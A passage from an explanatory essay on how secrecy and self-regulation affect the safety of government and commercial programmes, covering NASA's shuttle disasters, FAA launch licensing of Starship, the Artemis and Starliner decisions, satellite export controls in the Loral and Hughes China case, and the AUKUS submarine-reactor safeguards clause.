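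Dictatorship does not fully explain the secrecy, because democracies kept similar secrets. The United States had independent courts, newspapers and two competing parties when Hanford deliberately released radioactive iodine in 1949, yet local people did not find out until 1986. Britain withheld the full Windscale report for just over 30 years, almost as long as the Soviet Union took to admit the explosion at Mayak. The democracies differed more from the Soviet Union in how they responded once the facts came out. Congress created a safety board for the American weapons plants within about two years of the Hanford disclosures, and people outside the government could press for more.

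If secrecy was the main cause, a classified programme in a democracy carries much the same risk, because voters and reporters cannot object to a danger they have not heard of. Such a programme needs inspectors with security clearances. It should also be required to tell everyone who runs similar equipment about an accident and its real cause, even if the public cannot know. If the lack of courts, press and opposition mattered more, programmes in democracies have an advantage, but they lose some of it whenever the state exempts them from licensing or, as at Groom Lake, uses secrecy to end a lawsuit.

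The evidence from Mayak fits the first explanation better, and the evidence from Chernobyl fits the second better. Sharing more information among the government's own experts would have addressed the ignorance of Chernobyl's operators, but not the designers' failure to act on what they already knew.

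## NASA's crewed spacecraft and licensed private launches

Three months before Chernobyl, the American space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart because of a fault its engineers had also known about. NASA, the US civilian space agency, owned the shuttle, wrote its safety rules and decided when it could fly. In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, *Columbia*, after again flying with a known defect.

A private company needs a licence from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to launch a rocket. NASA does not need one for launches it runs itself. This exemption matters less than the one for government reactors, because the licence protects only people on the ground and in passing aircraft. The people on board have no outside safety regulator, whether the spacecraft belongs to NASA or to a company.

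### When a launch needs a licence

The FAA grants a licence only if the launch will not endanger public health and safety, property, or the country's national security and foreign policy interests. To measure the danger to the public, the operator multiplies the probability of each possible accident by the number of people it would kill or seriously injure, and adds up the results. Under Part 450, the FAA's launch rules, the total may not exceed 0.0001 casualties per launch, and the risk to any one person may not exceed 1 in a million. A separate limit applies to aircraft. The FAA can therefore license a test rocket that is quite likely to explode, as long as the explosion would happen where it could hurt very few people.

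Under 51 U.S.C. 50919, the licensing law does not apply to a launch that "the Government carries out for the Government". Ground Based Space Matters' *Unlicensed Government Launches* (2016), a space law blog article, splits this into two conditions. The payload must belong to the government, and the government must run the launch. The shuttle met both, but a company that carries a government satellite on its own rocket normally does not meet the second and needs a licence.

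The second test is hard to apply because private firms build most rockets and take part in most government launches. In 1990 NASA and the Department of Transportation disagreed about a NASA satellite that General Dynamics was to launch on its own rocket. The Justice Department decided that a launch needed no licence if the government was so involved that it effectively directed or controlled it. The blog suggests asking whose staff sit at the consoles and who can call off the launch. The exclusion is still narrower than section 110, under which a reactor company can become exempt from licensing by signing a contract. Congress has also specified that carrying a government astronaut does not make a launch governmental, so SpaceX needs a licence when it flies NASA crews.

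### A failed Starship flight

On 22 May 2026 SpaceX launched its Starship rocket from Texas for the 12th time. When the upper stage fired its engines to separate, the heat damaged the booster and the push turned it to an unexpected angle. Several of the booster's engines then failed to restart, and the booster hit the Gulf of Mexico at high speed and exploded. Nobody reported an injury or damage to public property.

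Five days later the FAA declared a mishap, which grounded Starship. Spaceflight Now's *FAA requires SpaceX-led mishap investigation before resumption of Starship launches* (2026) explains that nine kinds of event can trigger an inquiry, including debris outside the planned area and a failure to complete a flight as planned. SpaceX led the investigation, and the FAA took part in every step and had to approve the final report. BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. agency closes Starship review ahead of SpaceX’s next test flight* (2026) reports that the FAA closed the case on 13 July, after SpaceX identified four corrective actions. Closing an inquiry does not by itself permit another launch. After Starship's second flight, SpaceX had to complete 17 corrective actions and obtain a licence for the third, Fortune (2024) reported.

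The FAA can also suspend or revoke a licence, but has been reluctant to. In early 2025, Starship broke up on its seventh and eighth flights and dropped debris over busy Caribbean air routes. One airliner with 283 passengers was running low on fuel, so its pilot declared an emergency and flew through the debris zone to reach an airport. Vogell, Philip and Waldron (2026) found in *We're Too Close to the Debris* that neither the FAA nor the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, tried to suspend the licence. Before the ninth flight, the FAA did nearly double the area it closed to aircraft.

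Outsiders cannot easily check whether that was enough. When ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, requested the mishap reports on those three flights, the FAA let SpaceX object to the release of information it considered proprietary, then blacked out most of the text. ProPublica's *Club Med, a Disney Cruise and an Exploding Starship* reports that the FAA also withheld SpaceX's estimates of where the debris fell. Trade secrets can keep the public from learning about a danger, much as military secrets do.

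Fines for breaking a launch licence are rare and small. In September 2024 the FAA (2024) proposed $633,009 in penalties for two 2023 launches of SpaceX's smaller Falcon rockets. For one of them, SpaceX used a fuel depot that the FAA had not yet approved. SpaceX told lawmakers that it had notified the FAA of its changes in advance and that the FAA had not stopped it, according to Payload's *SpaceX vs. FAA*. The company had earlier paid a $175,000 fine for failing to submit safety data before a launch.

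### Who approves a NASA launch

In April 2026 NASA sent four astronauts around the Moon on Artemis II, using its own Orion capsule and Space Launch System rocket. The flight did not need an FAA licence. NASA's senior managers approved it after a flight readiness review, at which engineers, safety staff and the people running the programme each had to say whether they were ready.

NASA had an outside check on the danger to the public, but nobody outside the agency had a similar power to protect the crew. The US Space Force runs the launch range in Florida, and its officers can refuse a launch or destroy a rocket that goes off course. In 2022, during delays to the uncrewed Artemis I, NASA had to ask them for permission to keep the rocket on the pad for longer than the batteries in its self-destruct system were certified to last.

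| Power | SpaceX's Starship tests | NASA's Artemis II |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | The FAA, to protect the public | NASA; the Space Force, to protect the public |
| Inspect | The FAA | NASA's own staff and its Inspector General |
| Investigate a failure | SpaceX, with FAA oversight and approval | NASA; a presidential commission if a crew or crewed spacecraft is lost |
| Publish | The FAA, without trade secrets | NASA, its Inspector General and outside advisers |
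| Punish | The FAA can fine the company or suspend its licence | Nobody can fine NASA for a launch; NASA can pay its contractors less |

After the loss of *Columbia*, Congress provided for the presidential commission. The provision is a separate chapter of Title 51 of the U.S. Code, *National and Commercial Space Programs*.

### The seals on Challenger

*Challenger* lifted off on the cold morning of 28 January 1986 and broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two solid-fuel boosters. Two rubber O-rings should have sealed the joint, but cold rubber springs back slowly, so they did not close the gap in time.

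Engineers had found damaged O-rings in boosters recovered from earlier flights. NASA had known since 1982 that failure of the joint could destroy the shuttle. In July 1985 Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, placed a formal constraint on further launches because of the damage. He then waived it for each flight that followed, including *Challenger*'s last.

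On the evening before the launch, engineers at the booster's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, advised NASA not to fly below 53°F (12°C). That was the joint's temperature on the coldest flight so far, which also had the worst gas leak past a seal. Mulloy asked whether they wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers then discussed it in private, and one of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The company withdrew its objection. The NASA officials who gave final approval never heard about the argument.

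The engineers had not made their case well. They had compared temperatures only for the flights with damaged seals, and damage had occurred on warm days too. The Rogers Commission, which President Reagan appointed to investigate, also included the undamaged flights, as anyone at NASA or Thiokol could have done before the launch. Seals were damaged on three of the 20 flights with joints at 66°F or warmer and on all four colder flights. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of all four coldest flights being among the seven damaged ones would have been about 1 in 300.

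No safety official took part in the call with Thiokol, because nobody thought to invite one. Marshall's safety staff worked under the director of engineering, who was responsible for the hardware they were supposed to check. Managers had also been trying to fly more often, and each delay affected later missions. The sociologist Diane Vaughan later argued that managers had grown used to the damage flight by flight and mostly followed NASA's own rules in accepting it, rather than knowingly taking an unacceptable risk because of schedule pressure. If she is right, replacing the managers would not have helped much, and NASA needed someone who had not accepted the earlier damage.

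The commission recommended a safety office under an official who would report directly to NASA's Administrator and have no responsibility for running programmes. It also wanted the National Research Council, an outside scientific body, to oversee the redesign of the joint. It asked NASA to give the shuttle's manager more control over the field centres and to put more astronauts in management. NASA created the office in 1986 and resumed flights in 1988 with a new joint, but the safety teams working on the shuttle still depended on the shuttle programme for much of their money.

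### The foam that hit Columbia

On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam came off *Columbia*'s fuel tank and hit its left wing. On 1 February, as *Columbia* returned, hot gas entered through a hole in the wing and destroyed the shuttle. All seven astronauts died.

Foam had damaged shuttles since the first flight, although the tank was not supposed to shed any, and NASA had come to treat the damage as a maintenance problem. Three months earlier, foam from the same part of the tank had dented a booster, and managers decided to keep flying while they looked into it. They were also under pressure to finish a stage of the International Space Station by February 2004, and NASA had given some of them a screensaver that counted down the days.

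Engineers saw the impact on film the day after launch but could not tell how bad it was. They asked three times, through different channels, for military satellites or telescopes to photograph the wing. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the flight, cancelled one request after failing to find anyone who had formally made it. Boeing analysts used a computer model to estimate the damage, but the foam was about 400 times larger than the pieces in the model's test data. They assured managers that the shuttle could return safely, and their presentation lost most of the uncertainty as it passed up through management.

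The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that managers had reversed the burden of proof by requiring engineers to show that the shuttle was in danger before they could get photographs that might have revealed the danger. Months later, the board's researchers fired a piece of foam at a wing panel and made a hole about 16 inches across, which surprised even some people who suspected the foam. The board also thought NASA might have rescued the crew with another shuttle, *Atlantis*, if it had discovered the damage early in the flight.

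The safety staff were again too weak to force a decision. They attended the meetings but said little, and the programme they were checking paid for much of their work. The board concluded that NASA had nominally carried out the Rogers Commission's recommendation without making safety oversight independent.

### A technical authority inside NASA

The board's main structural recommendation was an independent technical authority, partly modelled on the Navy's reactor office. The authority would own the shuttle's technical requirements, and only it could grant waivers. It would decide which events counted as anomalies and check that each shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Under this system, Mulloy could not have waived his own launch constraint, and the shuttle's managers could not have decided alone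 that foam was a maintenance problem.

NASA first gave this authority to its chief engineer, who appointed senior specialists to make decisions in their own fields. In 2006 a new Administrator, Michael Griffin, spread it more widely. NASA now has separate technical authorities for engineering, safety and crew health. Their staff work alongside each programme, but the programme manager does not control their pay or budget. A manager who wants to depart from a requirement needs the relevant authority's agreement. If they disagree, the question goes up one level at a time, and the Administrator has final authority to decide.

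The new system had a difficult test in June 2006, before a launch of the shuttle *Discovery*. Foam had come off again on the previous flight, and NASA had not yet redesigned some of the remaining foam on the tank. The chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, both voted against launching. Griffin overruled them. They did not appeal further, because the astronauts could have sheltered on the space station if foam had damaged the shuttle. *Discovery* flew safely.

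Griffin heard the objections in person and had to justify his choice, a real improvement on 1986, when the final decision-makers did not know that anyone had objected. But he was also responsible for finishing the space station before the shuttle retired, and his safety officials could not stop him. The technical authority is an independent internal regulator, but it has only as much power as the Administrator allows.

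### The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel

Congress created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel after a fire during a ground test killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1 in 1967. It reviews NASA's safety and plans, holds public meetings and reports to both Congress and the Administrator. The panel cannot stop a flight or fine anyone. It is also less independent than the weapons plants' safety board, because the Administrator appoints its members.

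The panel had not prevented either shuttle disaster. After the *Columbia* board criticised the panel's lack of influence, all the panel's members resigned in September 2003, and NASA appointed a new panel.

In February 2026 the panel warned that Artemis III, which was to land astronauts on the Moon, carried a high risk because it depended on too many things that nobody had done before, including refuelling a Starship in space and using it as a lunar lander. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Safety Panel Warns of “High Risk” for Artemis III* quotes its concern that this "stacking of firsts" reduced the margin for error. NASA has since changed the mission. WRTV's *After splashdown, NASA pushes back on heat shield concerns spreading online* reports that the Artemis III crew will test equipment and docking in 2027 without going to the Moon. The panel may deserve some of the credit for the change, but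 NASA also had other reasons to make it, since Starship was far behind schedule.

In October, NASA's safety panel said it would recommend re-examining Artemis IV, the next mission meant to land on the Moon, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Safety Panel Concerned About Artemis IV, Future Access to LEO* (2026).

### Flying Orion's heat shield again

NASA had to decide whether to send people around the Moon with a type of heat shield that had already performed poorly. On Artemis I in 2022, charred material broke away from Orion's shield in more than 100 places. The capsule, which carried no crew, landed safely. NASA's Inspector General, an internal watchdog who reports to both Congress and the agency, warned in 2024 that a repeat could lead to the loss of the capsule or crew, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *NASA’s Orion Capsule Heat Shield Wore Away in More Than 100 Places*. The audit,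 NASA OIG's *NASA's Readiness for the Artemis II Crewed Mission to Lunar Orbit* (2024), also found that some of the bolts joining Orion to its service module had partly melted.

NASA traced the damage to the capsule's re-entry, in which it dipped into the atmosphere, rose and dipped again. Between the dips the shield's surface was cooler, but heat stored inside the shield kept producing gas. The material was not porous enough to let the gas out, so pressure built up and cracked it. Ground tests before the flight had not revealed the problem because they used much higher heating rates.

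In December 2024 NASA decided to keep the heat shield already fitted to Artemis II and change the spacecraft's return path. Replacing the shield would have delayed the flight further. Charles Camarda, a former astronaut and heat-shield engineer, called the decision "playing Russian roulette" with the crew's lives (Live Science, *Artemis II heat shield aced its blistering reentry, ghostly underwater photo reveals*).

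Artemis II returned safely on 10 April 2026. Gizmodo's *So How Did Artemis 2’s Heat Shield Hold Up?* reported that NASA's first inspection found the heat shield had "performed as expected, with no unusual conditions identified". According to WFTV, NASA planned a more detailed examination, including X-rays, and had already chosen a modified design for later missions.

The safe flight supports NASA's explanation, but one success is weak evidence that the risk was low, as with the four reactor start-ups of 2026. A better argument for NASA is that it had found a cause and reproduced the cracking in tests, which neither shuttle team had done before continuing to fly. The Inspector General had also publicly reported the danger two years before the launch. But NASA alone decided how much risk was acceptable, and it would have had to explain any further delay to the White House and Congress.

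### What went wrong with Starliner

NASA paid Boeing to develop the Starliner capsule and carry astronauts to the space station. Boeing kept ownership and much of the control over the design, but the capsule was subject to NASA approval. Starliner launched with its first crew, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, on 5 June 2024. Five thrusters failed as it approached the station, and Wilmore had to fly it by hand. Helium, which the propulsion system needs, leaked from seven of its eight manifolds.

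Boeing maintained that Starliner could bring the astronauts home, but NASA sent it back empty that September. Wilmore and Williams, whose test flight was supposed to last one or two weeks, returned on a SpaceX capsule the following March. The decision suggests that NASA had learned something from *Columbia*, since managers did not insist on proof that Starliner was dangerous.

NASA's investigation was much more critical of what happened before the launch. Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Boeing committed to Starliner-1 launch despite unclear timeline* (2026) summarises the three root causes the investigation found: NASA's hands-off contract gave it too little insight into the design, Boeing did not supervise its subcontractors properly, and the culture of NASA's own crew programme put Boeing's success ahead of technical rigour. NASA wanted a second capsule so that it would not have to rely on SpaceX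 alone, and a regulator that needs a company to succeed can become too lenient even without owning the company's spacecraft.

The same pressure affected how NASA described the accident. Investigators finished their report in November 2025, but NASA did not class the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, until it released a redacted version in February 2026. Administrator Jared Isaacman said NASA should have classed it that way from the start, and blamed internal pressure to keep Boeing in the programme and flights on schedule, according to ClickOrlando (2026).

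NASA has since clarified who is responsible for decisions during missions, and its managers now work directly with Boeing's. In June 2026 the safety panel reported that NASA and Boeing had resolved 22 of 28 anomalies from the flight. Overheating around the thrusters still had to be fixed before an uncrewed Starliner could fly.

### Private passengers have fewer protections

NASA can refuse to put its astronauts on a private spacecraft that does not meet its standards, but tourists have no such protection. Since 2004 Congress has largely barred the FAA from regulating the safety of people aboard commercial spacecraft, and in 2024 it extended the restriction until 1 January 2028. The FAA can act only after a flight has killed or seriously injured someone, or come close to doing so. Companies must tell passengers in writing that the government has not certified the vehicle as safe, and passengers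 must sign to show they accept the risk.

The pause was meant to let companies try different designs before regulators had enough experience to write good rules. It is easier to defend for a few adventurous passengers than for a regular service, because passengers cannot judge a rocket's design from a disclosure form.

The safety of the crew can be difficult to separate from that of the public, because a crew member's mistake can also send wreckage towards people on the ground. This happened in October 2014, when SpaceShipTwo, a rocket plane built for Virgin Galactic, broke up over California during a test flight after the co-pilot unlocked its movable tail too early. He died, and the other pilot survived. The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency that investigates accidents, blamed the builder, Scaled Composites, for not guarding against a single human error.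 It also found that FAA managers had filtered out some of their own engineers' questions to the company because the questions did not seem to concern public safety.

### Loosening the launch rules

Congress has told the FAA to promote private spaceflight as well as regulate it, the same combination of duties that discredited the Atomic Energy Commission. On 13 August 2025 President Trump issued Executive Order 14335, *Enabling Competition in the Commercial Space Industry*, which pushed the FAA further towards promotion. It called for faster licences, fewer environmental reviews and changes to Part 450. It also created a post to advise the transportation secretary on innovation and deregulation in the industry.

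Companies had good reasons to complain about Part 450. According to The Vanguard USA's *FAA proposes five rules to ease Part 450 launch licensing* (2026), six changes to a single licence took the FAA 10,747 hours of work. The five rules the FAA proposed in October 2026 mostly address this sort of burden. One would let a company describe parts of its safety analysis once instead of repeating them. Another would have it calculate the effect of a distant blast only on places where people are, not where they might be.

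Three more proposals, which bear more directly on safety, followed in November. One would let operators switch off a rocket's flight-abort system, which protects people below if the rocket goes astray, during certain phases, and another would clarify when they must use it, according to AVweb's *FAA Announces New Commercial Space Rules*. Later that month, a Starship booster veered offshore on its way back to the launch site and its flight-abort system destroyed it, The Vanguard USA's *SpaceX Catches Starship Upper Stage From Orbit on Flight 15* (2026) reports. Comments on the November proposals are due by 9 December, and *Cleared For Takeoff* (2026), a law firm's briefing, forecasts a larger overhaul in 2027.

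The total risk the rules allow also rises with the number of flights. The government expects 10,000 licensed launches and re-entries a year by 2035, according to Holland & Knight (2026). If every flight carried the maximum permitted risk of 1 in 10,000, the public could expect about one death or serious injury a year. Most flights should be well below the limit, but a rule written for a few dozen launches a year is worth reviewing before there are thousands.

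In July 2026, the FAA made the most far-reaching proposal, offering to waive 13 laws for commercial launches and launch sites, including the Clean Water Act and the Endangered Species Act. *Cleared for Launch* (Inman, Stimers and Perry, 2026) explains that the transportation secretary must first consult other agencies on whether the requirements are unnecessary to protect public safety, property and national interests. The waivers would apply only to activities that need an FAA licence or permit. NASA's own launches do not need one, so NASA would still have to follow these laws where they bind federal agencies, and could face stricter environmental rules than a private company launching from a neighbouring pad.

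## Export controls on satellites and submarine technology

The FAA licenses the rockets that American companies launch. A company that sends a satellite abroad for launch also needs permission under export controls, which cover listed goods, software and technical knowledge. Advice can count as an export, so an engineer who helps a foreign colleague repair a rocket may need a licence even if no hardware leaves the country. The State Department controls weapons and military services, while the Commerce Department controls products with both civilian and military uses, which now include advanced AI chips.

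In the 1990s two American satellite makers advised Chinese engineers on why their rockets had failed, and later accepted penalties of $52 million. Governments can decide to make similar transfers themselves. Under AUKUS, a 2021 pact, the United States and Britain plan to supply Australia with submarine reactors fuelled with weapons-grade uranium, and the three governments decide whether the transfer goes ahead.

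### American satellites on Chinese rockets

The *Challenger* accident left the shuttle unavailable for commercial satellites, and in 1988 the Reagan administration agreed to let China launch some of them. China signed agreements in 1988 and 1993 to protect the technology.

Officials worried more about the rockets than the satellites. Kan (2003) explains in *China*, a chronology for Congress, that the Long March rockets were developed from ballistic missiles and that some used the same boosters as China's intercontinental missiles. Advice on making satellite launches more reliable could therefore also improve nuclear missiles.

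After the Chinese army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989, Congress banned the export of satellites for launch in China unless the President waived the ban in the national interest. George H. W. Bush and Bill Clinton both issued waivers. In 1996 Clinton moved the licensing of commercial satellites from the State Department to the Commerce Department, which critics considered too close to exporters.

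### Two failed launches

On 26 January 1995 a Long March rocket exploded while carrying Apstar-2, a satellite built by Hughes. Hughes investigated the failure until August. According to a later Defense Department assessment, the company worked closely with Chinese engineers and showed them how to improve their "coupled loads analysis". This calculation predicts how the vibrations of a rocket and its satellite affect each other, so that engineers can make both strong enough. Hughes also pointed out serious flaws in how the Chinese modelled air pressure on the fairing, the shell around the satellite.

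A Commerce Department licensing officer reviewed Hughes's report and released it to China without consulting the State or Defense departments. Three years later, the Defense Department concluded that the help Hughes had given China was a "defense service", which only the State Department could license. Hughes therefore faced charges over an investigation whose report the Commerce Department had approved.

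The Chinese government rejected the criticism in a July 1999 reply that FAS (1999) reproduced. It argued that commercial launches commonly use this kind of calculation, and that the simplified model of the satellite reveals nothing about its real structure. This is a fair answer to the fear that China learned how to build Hughes satellites, but it doesn't address the Defense Department's concern that China learned how to build better rockets.

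The second failure came on 15 February 1996, when a new type of Long March rocket veered off course seconds after lift-off and hit a hillside. It was carrying Intelsat 708, a satellite built by Loral. Chinese officials reported six deaths, though some foreign witnesses suspected more.

Insurers would not cover further launches until someone outside China had confirmed the cause. Loral set up a review committee under one of its engineers, Wah Lim, with members from other satellite companies, including Hughes. The committee met in California in April and then in Beijing. Kan reports that it interviewed more than 100 Chinese engineers and technicians with no American official present, and produced over 200 pages of data and analysis. The committee sent China a report before Loral had consulted the State Department. Loral's executives told the U.S. government in May and gave it a detailed account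 in June.

Loral maintained that the Chinese had already traced the failure to a bad solder joint in the guidance system, a problem the company called "low-tech". The committee agreed with the diagnosis, ran no tests of its own and recommended more tests in China. But a second opinion from experienced engineers can be valuable even if it only helps the recipient decide where to look next.

Government analysts disagreed about the damage. At least three classified studies reportedly raised serious concerns, and one by a Defense Department office concluded that the two companies had harmed national security. The CIA's analysis at the time found no "proliferation concerns". In 1998 the Defense Department judged that Hughes's help had probably not changed the strategic balance with China.

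China reported 27 successful launches in a row from October 1996 to the end of 2002. The advice may have helped, but China's engineers also had strong reasons to correct the faults themselves after such public failures.

### The waiver and the Cox report

The Justice Department began a criminal investigation in September 1997. In February 1998 Clinton signed a waiver that let Loral export another satellite, Chinasat-8, for launch in China. His national security adviser had told him in a memo that the Justice Department said the waiver could seriously harm any prosecution of Loral. A jury might wonder why sharing such expertise was a crime if the President had just approved something similar.

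Loral's chairman, Bernard Schwartz, was a major donor to Clinton's party, so opponents suspected a favour. A Justice Department task force reportedly found no evidence that he had corruptly influenced the waiver decision. Under the rules, however, one official could grant a waiver that weakened a case other officials were building.

The House of Representatives set up a special committee under Christopher Cox, a Republican from California. Its members from both parties approved a classified report in December 1998 and published a declassified version in May 1999. The declassified report, available on GovInfo, accuses Loral's committee of performing an unlicensed defence service and making Chinese military rockets and missiles more reliable.

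Beyond satellites, the report accused China of stealing nuclear weapon designs from American laboratories. *The Cox Committee Report: An Assessment* (1999), by four scholars connected with Stanford University, called the report's language inflammatory and some of its conclusions unwarranted. The committee judged that by 2015 China could deploy up to 100 intercontinental missiles with as many as 1,000 warheads. In 2015 the Defense Department counted 50 to 60 such missiles, and independent estimates put China's entire stockpile at about 260 warheads. The committee was not strictly wrong, because it had described what China could do, but anyone who read its figures as a prediction would have been badly misled.

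### Penalties for the companies

Loral settled in January 2002 for $20 million. The U.S. Customs Service's *Customs Service Probe Hits Loral With $20 Million Fine* (2002) described this as the largest fine an American company had paid under the Arms Export Control Act. Loral paid $14 million to the government and could spend the other $6 million on better export controls. It neither admitted nor denied the charges, and the Justice Department dropped its criminal investigation.

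Hughes had sold its satellite business to Boeing in 2000. The State Department charged both companies with 123 violations and contrasted their attitude with Loral's cooperation. One charge was that Hughes had applied for a licence to use a Chinese interpreter, Shen Jun, without mentioning that his father was a general in the Chinese army. The companies agreed to a $32 million penalty in March 2003. Satellite Today's *Export Missteps Spur Reforms* (2003) reported that each company also had to appoint an outside compliance officer.

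These penalties came six to eight years after the events, and the companies could easily afford them. But the government had also examined the private firms' conversations and placed outsiders in their offices. The Commerce Department faced no similar penalty for releasing Hughes's report.

### What stricter licensing cost

In 1998 Congress passed a law returning all satellites to the Munitions List, the State Department's list of military items, effective 15 March 1999. Because this was a statute, no president could move them back alone. According to The Space Review, the President also had to certify to Congress, 15 days before any satellite export to China, that the export would not harm American launch companies or improve Chinese missiles.

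A communications satellite for a French customer now needed the same kind of licence as a weapon, and so did many of its parts. A foreign buyer might wait months for permission to discuss a design, and needed further permission to resell the satellite. The policy stopped American companies from using Chinese rockets, but it also gave China's launch customers a reason to avoid American suppliers. The European manufacturer Thales Alenia Space advertised satellites without controlled American parts, and China launched several of them.

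Estimates of the damage vary widely. The Aerospace Industries Association, which represents manufacturers, claimed in 2012 that the rules had cost the industry $21 billion in satellite revenue between 1999 and 2009, or about $2 billion a year. An earlier survey by the Commerce Department and the Air Force put lost foreign sales at roughly $600 million a year between 2003 and 2006. Even the lower figure depends on companies' judgements of which contracts they would have won.

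The American share of world satellite manufacturing revenue also fell, from about 63 per cent in the late 1990s to about 42 per cent in 2002-2006. The controls were only one possible cause. Telecommunications companies ordered far fewer satellites after the technology boom collapsed in 2000, and European governments had spent years helping their own manufacturers. In a market with perhaps 20 large orders a year, a few contracts can also change a country's share a lot. The evidence supports the view that the controls were costly to American companies, probably most of all to small suppliers that could not afford export lawyers, but it is not strong enough to estimate the cost precisely.

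The State and Defense departments told Congress in 2012 that most commercial communications satellites could safely come off the Munitions List. A January 2013 law restored the President's power to move them, and most moved to the Commerce Department's list in 2014. Military and intelligence satellites stayed under the State Department. The change helped companies sell to allies, but Congress kept the ban on launches in China, where the scandal had begun.

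### When the government is the exporter

Section 740.11 of the Commerce Department's export regulations (15 CFR 740.11) lets American agencies send many listed items abroad for official use without a licence. The State Department's equivalent exemption, 22 CFR 126.4, covers transfers of military equipment and services by an agency. Both rules also cover some contractors who act for the government, under conditions such as a contract or written instructions. A contractor who breaches those conditions can face penalties, but the agency cannot be fined for the instructions it gave.

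Large arms deals usually go through the Foreign Military Sales programme, in which the Defense Department buys equipment from a manufacturer and sells it to a foreign government. The State Department must approve the deal. If it exceeds a certain value, the President must also notify Congress, normally 30 days in advance, or 15 days for close allies. A company that sells directly to a foreign government needs a licence, and Congress also receives notice of the largest sales.

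Congress can block a notified sale only by passing a resolution that the President can veto, and it has never stopped a sale this way. In 2019 both houses passed resolutions to block arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. President Trump vetoed the resolutions, and the Senate failed to override the vetoes. Legislators have more influence before the formal notice, because administrations often delay a sale when senior members object in private.

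A sensible reason for these exceptions is that export controls serve the government's foreign policy, so an official who sends radar equipment to an ally is already using the judgement that a licence would require. But the same official may want the alliance, the sale and the jobs, and may be too optimistic about where the technology will end up. By contrast, when Loral wanted to talk to Chinese engineers, the department that could refuse permission had nothing to gain from the launch.

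### How AUKUS transfers a submarine reactor

Australia plans to replace six diesel submarines with eight nuclear-powered ones that carry conventional weapons. It will buy American submarines from the early 2030s. Britain and Australia will then build submarines to a new design, and Australia expects to receive the first Australian-built one in the early 2040s. The United States had previously shared its naval reactor technology only with Britain, starting in 1958.

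The three governments signed a naval propulsion agreement in August 2024, and it entered into force on 17 January 2025. It allows the two suppliers to transfer secret reactor information, equipment and fuel. The fuel will arrive inside complete, welded power units, which should last the submarine's whole life. Congress did not reject the agreement when it had the chance. It has also required the President to certify, before any American submarine is transferred, that the sale will not weaken the US Navy's undersea forces. Elbridge Colby, a senior Defense Department official, said in November 2026 that a president would decide in the 2030s whether to go ahead, according to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*.

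Companies needed a separate rule change, because Australian shipyards cannot work on American submarines if every drawing requires a licence. Since September 2024, an exemption in the State Department's rules has let approved firms and agencies in Australia, Britain and the United States exchange most military technology without a licence. To qualify, Australia and Britain had to adopt export controls comparable to America's. The exemption excludes a list of especially sensitive items and does not replace the propulsion agreement, which still governs the reactors and their fuel.

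This is looser than the treatment of Loral, but exports are still controlled. The governments vet recipients in advance for membership of the group, instead of deciding on each export. Firms must keep records, and a company that passes technology to an outsider still breaks the law.

Australia also set up a safety regulator for the reactors on 1 November 2025, under Michael Drake. The Australian Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Australia* (2026) describes the regulator as independent, but it belongs to the defence portfolio, so it resembles the British military's internal regulators more than the civilian ONR.

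### The clause that suspends safeguards

Australia has promised under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) never to acquire nuclear weapons. The IAEA verifies such promises through safeguards, which involve keeping accounts of a country's nuclear material and inspecting the places that hold it. Submarines are hard to inspect because they spend months at sea and their owners do not want foreigners studying the reactors.

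The treaty bans nuclear explosives but does not mention submarines. The IAEA's model safeguards agreement, INFCIRC/153, deals with the gap in paragraph 14, which became Article 14 of Australia's own agreement. It works as follows:

1. The country tells the IAEA about the military activity. It must make clear that it has not promised to keep the material for peaceful use, and that it will not use the material in nuclear explosives.
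2. The country and the IAEA agree on an arrangement that identifies, as far as possible, when safeguards will stop and start again. The country must keep the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of the material outside safeguards.
3. The IAEA must give its agreement promptly. It can negotiate over timing, procedures and reports, but it does not approve the military activity and has no right to secret information about it.

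The IAEA therefore cannot veto a submarine programme, but it can insist on better procedures before agreeing to an arrangement. This matters under AUKUS because the propulsion agreement forbids any transfer of nuclear material to Australia until an Article 14 arrangement is in place.

Outside experts estimate that an American-type submarine reactor contains several hundred kilograms of weapons-grade uranium. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a first bomb.

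The IAEA and Australia are still negotiating the details. IAEA's *Naval nuclear propulsion* (2024) lists the open questions: how long the arrangement lasts, what inspectors may check before the fuel enters it, and when normal safeguards resume. They are also discussing the boundaries of the "material balance area", a zone in which inspectors compare the material that enters and leaves with what remains. If the fuel is in welded units, inspectors might count them and check that nobody has opened them, without looking inside. They would still depend on the supplier's statement of how much uranium each unit contained.

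### Will other countries copy Australia?

Critics worry that another country could later use the same clause to remove enriched uranium from inspection and then build a weapon with it. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment, an American research organisation, made this argument within days of the AUKUS announcement. Few critics think Australia wants a bomb, but Iran, which can enrich its own uranium, had already told the IAEA in 2018 that it intended to build naval reactors.

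An analysis in InDepthNews argues that the terms for Australia and for Brazil, which is building its own submarine, will influence every later case. China also objects on legal grounds that the treaty's drafters did not intend nuclear-armed countries to hand over such material for military use. It wants all IAEA member states to decide how the clause applies.

Australia, Britain and the United States reply that the treaty's drafters foresaw nuclear-powered ships and wrote the clause for them, and that the treaty permits transfers at any level of enrichment if they are not for weapons. They also defend the IAEA's practice of negotiating confidentially with each country. In the Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office's *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026), a British diplomat dismissed China's objections as politically motivated and called the claim that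 the IAEA's Board of Governors would not see the result "categorically false". The Board will receive the arrangement for "appropriate action", but it is unclear from that phrase whether the Board can reject the terms.

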